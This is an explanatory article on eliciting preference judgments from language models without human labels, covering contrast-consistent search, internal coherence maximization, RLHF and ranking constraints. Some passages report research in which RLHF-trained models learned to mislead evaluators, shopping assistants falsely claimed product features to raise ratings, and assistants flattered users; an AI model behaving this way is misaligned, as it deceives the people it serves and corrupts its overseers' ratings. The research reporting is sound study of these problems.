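# Eliciting Language Models' Preference Judgments from Consistency, Without Human Labels

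## What does it mean to elicit a preference judgment without labels?

Label-free elicitation, or unsupervised elicitation, means getting a language model to express judgments it can already make, without showing it any correct answers. Researchers first developed it for questions of fact, such as whether a solution to a math problem is right. Some have since applied it to preference judgments, which are judgments that one of two options is better by a stated or implied standard, for example that one reply is more helpful than another.

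The two best-known methods use consistency in place of human labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for answers in a model's internal activity. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train a chat assistant, so what the method labels "better" can affect how an assistant behaves.

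### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, a network that developers train only to predict the next piece of text in a collection of web pages, books and code. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes a base model as a map of the statistical distribution of human language. A base model has not been trained as an assistant. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are common in its training text.

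The easiest remedy is to put worked examples before the question. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early prompt made of fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, which a base model tends to continue in the same style. Such in-context examples change only the model's input. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a set of chosen examples smaller than the original training data.

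The classic method for training an assistant from human comparisons comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give responses with high scores. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

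The scores have a definite meaning under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is now one part of a longer process, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

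As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to extract a judgment from these activations, such as whether a sentence is true.

### Eliciting and teaching

The case for doing without labels depends on an assumption about pretraining, the text-prediction stage. Wen and colleagues state that base models have already learned rich representations of concepts such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so later training should only have to bring them out. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish more precisely between eliciting a capability and teaching one. Training elicits a capability when it surfaces structure that the model already had but could not readily use, and teaches one when it adds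 predictive structure that the model lacked.

Decent evidence supports the assumption. Marks and colleagues point out that tools for splitting a base model's activations into separate features usually still work after assistant training, which suggests that the model keeps most of its concepts. A stronger claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reviews both sides. Supporters note that a few examples, a few altered parameters or a good prompt can be enough to adapt a base model to a complex task. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with extensive fine-tuning, and that nobody had defined "knowledge" precisely.

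It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether training elicited a particular skill or created it. Donoway and colleagues stress that, before training, a latent capability can look exactly like an absent one. Improvement after training doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning data may contain human-written answers or a stronger model's outputs, in which case the new ability may have come from the data.

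Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much came from the data. Show the model the training labels one at a time, and record how many bits of surprise each one causes before the model updates on it. Then subtract the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of fresh examples:

excess description length = (total surprise at first sight of n labels) − n × (average surprise of the finished model on new examples)

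The remainder is the predictive information that training moved from the labels into the parameters. Random labels score near zero because the model predicts them poorly throughout training, and the finished model predicts new ones no better than it did at the start.

A label-free method avoids part of this difficulty. Because it uses no outside answers, any accuracy must come from the model, the wording of the task and the consistency rules. It therefore cannot recover a standard that appears in none of them. When Wen and colleagues invented a private preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance at finding it.

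It is not obvious whether "helpful" is closer to arithmetic or to the sun poems. Base models are trained on text that uses the word in many settings. But people use it to mean several different things, which is already a problem when humans do the labelling.

### The trouble with human labels

Human labels are worth avoiding when they are expensive or unreliable. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate people reproduces their mistakes, and that a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect.

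*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) includes an experiment that separates approval from correctness. The researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, the model had no incentive to improve its explanations, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Training on the ordinary, imperfect reward raised approval much more, but evaluators also accepted wrong work more often.

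Sometimes raters lack the skill. Wen and colleagues asked five people, who were right about 60% of the time, to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Models trained on the true labels were right about 80% of the time.

Human raters also often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater, to save money. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets with several raters per pair and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the disagreements examined. Length was the most common cause. For example, raters split over two answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Reward models trained on such data still clearly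 favored one response in the divisive pairs, much as they did when all the raters agreed.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and doubt that every rating expresses a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that clear differences in quality probably yield stable preferences, but worry about value-laden and ambiguous cases.

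They note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will pass any consistency test while measuring something other than what the designers intended. The same may happen with a model whose labels researchers select for consistency.

### One pair of responses, four targets

Suppose a user asks an assistant for comments on a plan for a meal-delivery business. Response A says in three blunt sentences that each delivery costs more than the customer pays, so every new customer adds to the loss, and the plan fails as it stands. Response B spends a page praising the user's vision and suggesting a loyalty scheme and a warmer colour for the logo, but misses the flaw. A researcher asking which response is better might want a method to recover at least four different things.

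| Target | Definition | Likely choice | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of a typical rater | What a person hired to compare responses would usually pick | Probably B | Hire more raters |
| Majority view of a named group | What most members of a stated population would pick | Depends on the group | Poll the group |
| The model's own understanding of "more helpful" | The verdict that follows from the concept as the model learned it in pretraining | Unclear before testing | Vary the wording and the cases, and compare verdicts |
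| The user's reflective preference | What this user would prefer after being informed and thinking it through | Usually A | No agreed procedure |

The guess that a typical rater picks B rests on mixed evidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects findings that longer responses are overrepresented among those raters choose, and that matching the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of being chosen. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated the quality of sycophantic responses, which affirm the user's own view, 9% higher on average. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one when asked which they would continue with. They tended to explain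 that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested something close to the business-plan case, with 198 people receiving feedback on their own emails and another 200 discussing policy. One version of the assistant had instructions to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user pushed back on its answers to factual questions, it stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the same model without those instructions. But participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably.

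By contrast, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of responses that differed mainly in flattery, and human raters chose the flattering one only about half the time. This may be because flattery works less well on a paid rater reading someone else's conversation than on the person being flattered. A rater who works out the delivery costs will choose A in any case, but it is unclear whether a typical rater, with no money in the business, would work them out.

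Naming a group removes some of this vagueness. Most bank lenders would presumably choose A, while most first-time founders might choose B, and each result would be correct for its own group. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to a specific group's stated preferences, not to "human values" in general. A majority label also omits how many people agreed, so 51 founders out of 100 yield the same label as all 100. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent particular social groups, and treats how to combine votes as a normative choice.

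The third target is the model's understanding of a word such as "helpful". In their comparison task, Wen and colleagues ask the model to judge the claim that one response "is more helpful and harmless than" the other. The verdict depends on what the model learned from text in which people call things helpful, including both auditors' reports and thank-you notes. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models preferred the flattering response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, far more often than people did. Those models had been through assistant training, though, so the figure is weak evidence about a base model's concept of helpfulness. Wen and colleagues want humans to check whether a model interprets a written principle as intended. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, Wen, Ankner and colleagues add that someone still has to write the task description.

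A model that understood "helpful" perfectly might still miss what the user wants overall. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences about goodness of a kind, such as what makes a better piece of feedback, from all-things-considered preferences. The user's reflective preference is of the second kind. It resembles what *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) calls informed preferences: what I would want the system to do "if I were rational and informed". The idea has a long history in ethics. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* says that the most influential subjective accounts of well-being define a person's good as what they would want under idealised conditions, such as knowing about their options.

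A user who learned about the delivery costs would normally be glad of response A. But another user might already know the business will lose money, have savings set aside for it, and plan to run it for two years as a gift to an isolated town. That user might, on reflection, have preferred B. So "the accurate response" usually coincides with the fourth target, but can't safely replace it.

### Which targets have an answer key

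Whether each delivery loses money is a question of fact that someone can check from the arithmetic today or the accounts in a year. Burns and colleagues confined CCS to questions like this, with well-defined answers. Researchers can sensibly build trust in label-free methods by testing them on questions whose answers are available before using them on questions whose answers will only come later.

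Hindsight is the nearest thing to a later check on the user's reflective preference. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that customers, simulated by a language model, gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual benefit fell below zero, partly because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the simulated customers saw the outcome of their purchase before rating, satisfaction and benefit rose together. A study with human participants also favoured the hindsight version.

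Liang and colleagues could score benefit because they had written down each customer's requirement in advance. A purchase that missed the requirement scored −1, and one that met it scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. We have no such record of what the founder of the meal-delivery business requires from life. A year of trading would show whether the plan failed, but it would also change the founder, who might come to value the attempt or to resent everyone who encouraged it. *On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity and indeterminacy among the problems with defining value as what an idealised self would want, and both arise here. Different ways of informing the founder could lead to different preferences, and choosing between them requires the kind of standard that the idealisation was meant to supply. Some philosophers look for that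 standard in coherence among a person's own judgments, an approach called reflective equilibrium.

Benchmarks still need gold labels, which are the labels their makers treat as correct. For the comparison task on the Alpaca dataset, Wen and colleagues used the majority vote of four human raters. A high score on this task shows agreement with the first of the four targets, even if the method was meant to find a different one.

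## How does contrast-consistent search read an answer from a model's activations?

CCS trains a probe without labels by using the fact that, for any clear-cut statement, either it or its denial is true, but not both. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few other features inside a language model would behave this way. If the probe finds a direction in the model's activations that fits this pattern, the direction is probably related to truth.

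### Building the pairs

The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions. The researcher turns each one into a contrast pair, which is the same text completed with opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Any two mutually exclusive answers work, so the pair for a film review can use "positive" and "negative". A preference also works if it is phrased as a claim. For the meal-delivery plan, the text would contain the plan, both responses and the claim "Response A is more helpful than Response B", followed by "True" in one version and "False" in the other.

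The researcher then runs both halves of each pair through the model and records the activations at the last token, the final word or piece of a word in the text. Burns and colleagues usually took them from the last layer.

The two halves differ in their last word, and also in whether they are true. The last word is a nuisance, because a probe could look perfectly consistent just by giving a high score to everything that ends in "Yes". To remove its effect, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" halves and subtract that average from each of them. They then do the same, separately, for the "No" halves:

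φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ(x⁺) is the list of activations for a "Yes" half and μ⁺ is the average over all "Yes" halves. φ(x⁻) and μ⁻ are the equivalents for the "No" halves. This step centres both groups on zero, and the hope is that truth is then the main remaining difference between the halves of a pair.

The subtraction can fail when most questions have the same correct answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* considers the extreme case where the right answer to every question is "Yes". The "Yes" half of every pair is then true, so the average of those halves includes whatever marks a statement as true, and subtracting that average removes this signal along with the effect of the word "Yes". Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing their datasets, which requires labels. On film reviews, CCS got considerably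 worse once the split reached 20/80. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found a less regular pattern in a newer model. Training only on correct solutions to math problems made CCS significantly worse, but to their surprise, training only on incorrect ones did not.

Comparisons should mostly avoid this problem, because a researcher can randomize the order of the two responses. "Response A is better" will then be true about half the time, without anyone having to check which response is better.

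### The loss

The probe itself is very simple:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

θ is a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b, and leaves the language model alone. Write p⁺ for the score of the "Yes" half and p⁻ for the score of the "No" half. Training tries to minimise this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

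loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The other part is the confidence term, which is small when at least one score is close to 0.

| Scores (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9 − 0.9)² = 0 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
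| (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe that gives 0.5 to every statement is perfectly consistent but useless, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to penalize it. The confidence term wouldn't work alone either, because it would be zero for a probe that scored every statement 0. The consistency term gives that probe the maximum penalty of 1.

Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and a result above 0.5 means "Yes". For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the average is 0.9, so the answer is "Yes". If both scores are 0.9, there is no answer because the average is exactly 0.5.

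Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, noticed that this rule boils down to a simpler one. The answer is "Yes" whenever

θ · (φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0

So b drops out, and only the difference between the two halves matters. They also advise against treating the scores as probabilities. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. On one reading-comprehension dataset, the encoder probe's scores suggested much more confidence than the decoder probe's, but the encoder probe was right 52% of the time and the decoder probe 98%.

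### Which end means "true"?

Swapping the scores in the top row of the table to (0.1, 0.9) leaves the loss at 0.01. Similarly, if a probe is consistent, reversing the signs of θ and b flips every verdict without changing the loss. Training therefore finds a line through the space of activations, but the loss does not determine which end means "true".

Burns and colleagues chose the sign by scoring each test set both ways and reporting the higher accuracy. This takes one bit of information from the labels and means that no result can fall below 50%. Fry and colleagues found that random directions averaged 64% across five datasets, against 71% for CCS and 87% for a probe trained on labels. Without the choice of sign, random directions would average 50%. A CCS score in the low seventies is therefore much less impressive than it looks against a 50% baseline.

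In principle, one can find the sign without labels by using "and" to join two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides, such as "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237". If their truth values are opposite, the joined statement is false, so the side it lands on is the false side. This depends on the model representing "and" properly. Burns and colleagues describe the method in an appendix but used labels to choose the sign in their evaluations, as did Fry, Canavan and their colleagues.

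If a reward model used a good probe with the wrong sign, it would mark the worse response as better in most pairs, and training would push the assistant towards worse responses. A person could presumably fix the sign by looking at a few obvious comparisons, though this would still require a little human input.

### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all small by current standards, on ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, logical inference, story endings, factual questions and common sense. They used about 1,000 examples from most datasets and around nine prompt wordings per dataset.

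Their main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which gives the model a question without worked examples and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often favour one answer regardless of the question, so the team shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time. This calibration raised the baseline's accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. They left the model T0 out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

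CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, four points above calibrated prompting, while a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting.

However, most of the four-point gain comes from one model, T5, which went from 58.8% to 71.5%. Averaged across the other four models, the gain is under two points, and on RoBERTa, CCS did about two points worse than prompting.

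Some other results are more persuasive than the headline average. Probes trained on one dataset usually worked on others, including ones with different answer words. Training on Amazon product reviews gave an average accuracy of 71.8% across datasets, so the probe can't just have learned a quirk of the reviews. The team also tried CCS on a version of the model DeBERTa whose outputs carried little information about the answer because of how the team had arranged the text. CCS classified Amazon reviews with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the outputs.

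Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that has learned to imitate text might keep giving wrong answers, even if it still represented the right ones internally. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

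This is weaker evidence than it seems. Burns and colleagues say in a footnote that a prefix with *correct* answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have disrupted the model because the text was unusual, not because the answers were false. The result also depended on where they took the activations. CCS was robust on UnifiedQA's encoder, but on the decoder its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as it did with prompting.

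Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) later built a cleaner test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually still tracked the correct answer, especially in the middle layers. This result supports the general idea of reading knowledge from activations, but it isn't specific to the CCS loss.

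### How much work does the consistency term do?

Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no explicit consistency term. It subtracts the "No" half of each pair from the "Yes" half and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component). It then classifies each question by which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. This method scored 70.1%, about one point below CCS. In Fry and colleagues' comparison, it scored 73.1% and CCS scored 71.1%.

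The success of contrast-consistent search seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair are almost identical, and once normalisation has removed the effect of the last word, truth is often the largest difference left. Many methods that look for a large difference will find it. This would also explain why random directions do better than expected.

The principal component does reward consistency indirectly, however. Suppose u and v are the positions of the "Yes" and "No" halves along some direction. The variance of their difference is

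Var(u − v) = Var(u) + Var(v) − 2 Cov(u, v)

The two variances are large when the activations spread out along the direction, which is roughly the purpose of the confidence term. The covariance part is large when u and v move in opposite directions, which is roughly the purpose of the consistency term.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tried to separate the two influences by removing one term of the loss at a time. They used Llama 2 7B and five datasets on which CCS works well. Average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term.

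They explain that consistency alone is too easy to satisfy. Along a direction where the activations barely vary, both halves of every pair have values near zero and get scores of about 0.5. Those scores add up to 1, which satisfies the consistency term even though the probe has learned nothing. The confidence term pushes the search towards directions with high variance, and in well-made contrast pairs, truth tends to lie along one of them.

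Consistency does have some effect. Schouten and Bloem also took activations from the full stop after the answer instead of from the answer itself. On three datasets, the top principal component then scored only 51–56%, while CCS typically scored 92–98%. The largest difference between the halves was no longer truth, which showed up in the second or fourth component. They conclude that the aim should be *relative* consistency, meaning how completely the two halves cancel out compared with how much the activations vary along that direction anyway.

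For preferences, this suggests that the contradiction between "A is better" and "A is not better" will help little on its own in identifying the model's judgment. The researcher also needs pairs in which the intended judgment is one of the largest differences between the two statements.

### Later versions

Fry and colleagues replaced the probabilities with two distances. Along a candidate direction, the squared gap between the halves of a pair should be large, and the square of their sum should be small:

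loss = λ × (mean squared sum) − (1 − λ) × (mean squared gap)

With a well-chosen λ, this averaged 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS. But λ was chosen using labels, so part of the improvement may come from the extra supervision.

Schouten and Bloem turned the search into an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that returns every direction at once, ranked by how strongly the two halves oppose each other. The result therefore doesn't depend on a random starting point. On one inference dataset, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 random starts.

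The ranking also helps detect poor pairs. If one direction stands out, the pairs have probably isolated a single feature. On a dataset of everyday causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top one tracked whether an answer was pleasant, and the second matched the correct answer 70% of the time. Other researchers have shown, by proof and experiment, that CCS can find features unrelated to truth.

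EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, added a requirement to contrast-consistent search that a statement and its paraphrase should get about the same score. Another proposal normalises clusters of similar pairs separately, to remove distracting features. Canavan and colleagues tried this normalisation on math problems that mentioned a professor's opinion about the answer and found no appreciable gain. Contrast-consistent ranking adapts contrast-consistent search to put several items in order.

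### A direct test on preferences

The original datasets didn't involve judging which of two assistant responses was better, but the revised version of Wen and colleagues' paper on ICM includes such a test. They trained CCS probes with the original settings on three tasks and reported the best accuracy over all layers and both signs. The table compares these scores with the approximate zero-shot accuracy they reported for the Llama base models.

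| Task | Zero-shot prompting | CCS, best layer and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: is response A more helpful and harmless than response B? | 50% | 53% |
| GSM8K: is this solution to a math problem correct? | 48% | 67% |
| TruthfulQA: is this answer to a question that invites misconceptions correct? | 60% | 63% |

The Alpaca result is hard to distinguish from chance. With 933 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points. A probe that guessed at random would average about 51% if the better sign were chosen, and choosing the best of many layers would raise this further.

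CCS is far ahead of zero-shot prompting on the math solutions but only about three points ahead on TruthfulQA. Both tasks are about facts, so the table doesn't clearly show that CCS works for facts and fails for preferences.

CCS may have failed on Alpaca for a few reasons. Burns and colleagues point out that it needs a model that can judge a claim and does so while processing the text. Comparing two long responses in a single pass, with no reasoning in between, is probably much harder than recognising a happy film review. A probe trained on the raters' labels could help explain the failure. If it also scored near 50%, the activations probably contain no simple direction for the raters' preference.

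The other likely explanation is that the activations contain the judgment, but other features are more prominent. Two responses to the same request differ in length, tone, format and other ways, any of which could affect the activations more strongly than helpfulness does. ICM reached 68% on the same task, so Llama base models evidently contain usable information about what raters prefer, even if it doesn't lie along a direction that CCS can find.

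The probe probably didn't find the model's own concept of helpfulness either. It agreed with a majority of four raters only 53% of the time, and a reasonable understanding of "more helpful and harmless" should agree with them much more often.

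## What do consistency constraints rule out when the target is a preference?

CCS and ICM both need rules about which answers can go together. These rules come from logic and arithmetic when the target is a fact, and from the theory of choice when it is a preference. The rules for preferences exclude most possible sets of answers, but hardly any of the opinions a researcher would want to tell apart.

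### The rules for facts and for preferences

CCS relies on negation, the rule that a statement and its denial have opposite truth values. Another rule is entailment, by which "Fido is a dog" must be true if "Fido is a poodle" is true. For their math and TruthfulQA tasks, Wen and colleagues use a third rule, that two different answers to the same question cannot both be right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes the equivalents for preferences:

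- Asymmetry: if A is better than B, then B is not better than A.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Completeness: for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

Philosophers usually treat asymmetry as part of what "better" means, but they argue about the other two.

Asymmetry works much like negation, and transitivity resembles entailment because two verdicts settle a third. But the rule that different answers to the same question can't both be right can sometimes help show which label means "right", which the preference rules can't do. For example, it is consistent to call one of three different answers to a sum right and the other two wrong. Swapping the labels would make two different answers right, which breaks the rule. Swapping all the verdicts in a ranking just turns it upside down, and the new ranking is as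 consistent as the original.

For the Alpaca comparisons, Wen and colleagues use asymmetry as the only consistency rule, and only to block degenerate solutions. ICM mainly rewards labels that the model can predict from one another, and a set of identical labels would be very easy to predict.

### Counting what is left

Suppose a researcher has m separate pairs of responses and asks about each pair in both orders whether the first response is better. There are four possible combinations of answers per pair, so 4^m in total. Asymmetry excludes "yes" to both questions. It allows "no" to both, which could mean a tie, so a researcher who wants a winner must also require the two answers to be opposite. That leaves two combinations per pair:

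2^m of the 4^m labellings

With ten pairs of responses, each shown in both orders, requiring the same response to win both times cuts the possible labellings from 1,048,576 to 1,024. These 1,024 are all the possible ways to pick a winner from each pair, so the requirement rules out only labellings that depend on the order of the responses.

Transitivity helps only when the same item appears in several comparisons. With n items there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) ways to choose a winner from every pair. Only n! of these form a ranking. The rest contain at least one cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

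| Items | Ways to choose all the winners | Rankings | Share that are rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

The first row is the one that applies to Alpaca, which has two responses per request. Transitivity excludes nothing there.

Five responses to the same request form ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible sets of pairwise preferences. Requiring the preferences to be transitive rules out 904 of them. The remaining 120 are all the possible rankings of the five responses, including the correct one and its reverse. A single comparison that the researcher trusts would remove another 60, because half of the rankings put any given pair in the wrong order.

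Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use an old measure of how close a set of verdicts comes to a ranking. If item i wins s_i of its comparisons, the number of three-item cycles is

T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i−1)/2

For five items with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, the number of cycles, T, is 10 − 10 = 0. If every item wins twice, T is 10 − 5 = 5, the maximum for five items. The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is that maximum, so it is 1 for the first set and 0 for the second.

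A judge can get a perfect consistency score by shuffling the items and reporting comparisons that fit the shuffled order, but as Pokharel and colleagues point out, it will produce a different ranking next time. They found a milder version of this problem when three language models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Llama always had the fewest cycles, while Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next. They add that neither measure can detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

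Stable judges can be wrong too. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small models whose verdicts were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. The five people who guessed bloggers' gender for Wen and colleagues were perfectly consistent, but they were right just 53.8% of the time on the examples that the team used as training labels.

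### The rules applied to the business plan

In the meal-delivery example, response A is blunt but useful, while response B is longer and more flattering. Here is how four simple rules for choosing between them fare:

| Rule | Choice when A comes first | Choice when B comes first | Satisfies asymmetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the first response | A | B | No |
| Choose the longer response | B | B | Yes |
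| Choose the more flattering response | B | B | Yes |
| Choose the more useful response | A | A | Yes |

Asymmetry eliminates the first rule, which is useful because language models often favour a response because of its position. Neither asymmetry nor transitivity can distinguish the other three, because any rule that scores each response and picks the higher score produces a ranking, apart from ties. The score could be a measure of usefulness or a word count.

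Transitivity can even exclude a sensible rater. Suppose there is a third response, C, which politely works through the delivery costs over two pages. C is the most accurate, followed by A and then B. B is the warmest, followed by C and then A. A is the shortest, followed by B and then C. Suppose also that a rater prefers whichever of two responses wins on at least two of these qualities. A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on warmth and brevity, and C beats A on accuracy and warmth. These preferences form a cycle, so transitivity excludes this rater, who considers three relevant qualities, but allows one who only counts words.

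### Contrast-consistent ranking

Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapted CCS to rank lists of items in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, and tried several losses. One advantage is that a single list supplies plenty of training data, since eight items make 28 pairs.

The pairwise version appends "Yes" or "No" to a question such as "Is item A more positive than item B?" and applies the original CCS loss. That loss does not prevent cycles across pairs.

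The other versions put each item into its own short text, such as "The size of country A is" followed by a blank, and train the probe to give the item a score s between 0 and 1. The team tried the CCS loss on pairs of these scores, but it pushes every pair towards 0 and 1, whereas the items in a ranking can be close together or far apart. The margin loss is more flexible. For each pair, it simplifies to

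loss = max(0, m − |s_A − s_B|)

With m set to 0.2, the probe pays a penalty whenever two scores are less than 0.2 apart. It doesn't matter which is higher. The triplet loss compares two items with a third, C, and requires C to be closer to one of them than to the other by the same margin:

loss = max(0, m − | |s_C − s_A| − |s_C − s_B| |)

Finally, the listwise loss applies to all the items together and pushes the probe to use each rank exactly once. With four items, the probe gives each item four scores, one for each level the item might reach in the ranking. One term of the loss pushes the sum of the items' scores towards four at the first level, three at the second, two at the third and one at the fourth. Another term pushes every score towards 0 or 1.

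Stoehr and colleagues say they designed the listwise loss because the other losses do not guarantee transitivity. A probe that judges pairs can produce cycles, but one that gives each item a single score cannot, because the items can always be sorted by score. The margin and triplet versions score items this way, so they are already transitive, and their losses mostly favor scores that are spread out, a bit like the confidence term in CCS.

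As with CCS, the consistency constraints don't determine which end of a ranking is preferred. The team therefore treated A > B > C and C > B > A as equivalent and reported whichever direction fitted better. With this scoring, random rankings of four items get 69% of pairs right on average, not 50%.

They tested the method on two small models, DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), across six datasets. Tasks included ranking adjectives by intensity ("small", "smaller", "tiny", "microscopic"), countries by size, people by wealth as stated in a passage, and entities in a news story by their importance to it. They left out lists with ties.

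Contrast-consistent ranking beat prompting on the same model, and the triplet loss did best on average. With that loss, the small models performed about as well as a prompted model with 7 billion parameters. Performance fell on tasks that depended on a passage, especially for DeBERTa. Probes trained on some lists still worked to some extent on others, particularly for the adjectives, where the lists resembled one another.

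These are good results for such small models, but every task has a stated criterion and a reference order. Because the word "size" is in the text, the probe has a good chance of finding size. A request for the "better" response doesn't specify a criterion, and the loss can't determine one because every well-spread ranking satisfies it.

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies contrast pairs to real preferences. Like the simpler alternative to CCS, it uses the direction along which the two halves of each pair differ most. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, this method agreed well with the human majority, scoring about 0.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy. Across six other datasets, it beat prompting for every model but one.

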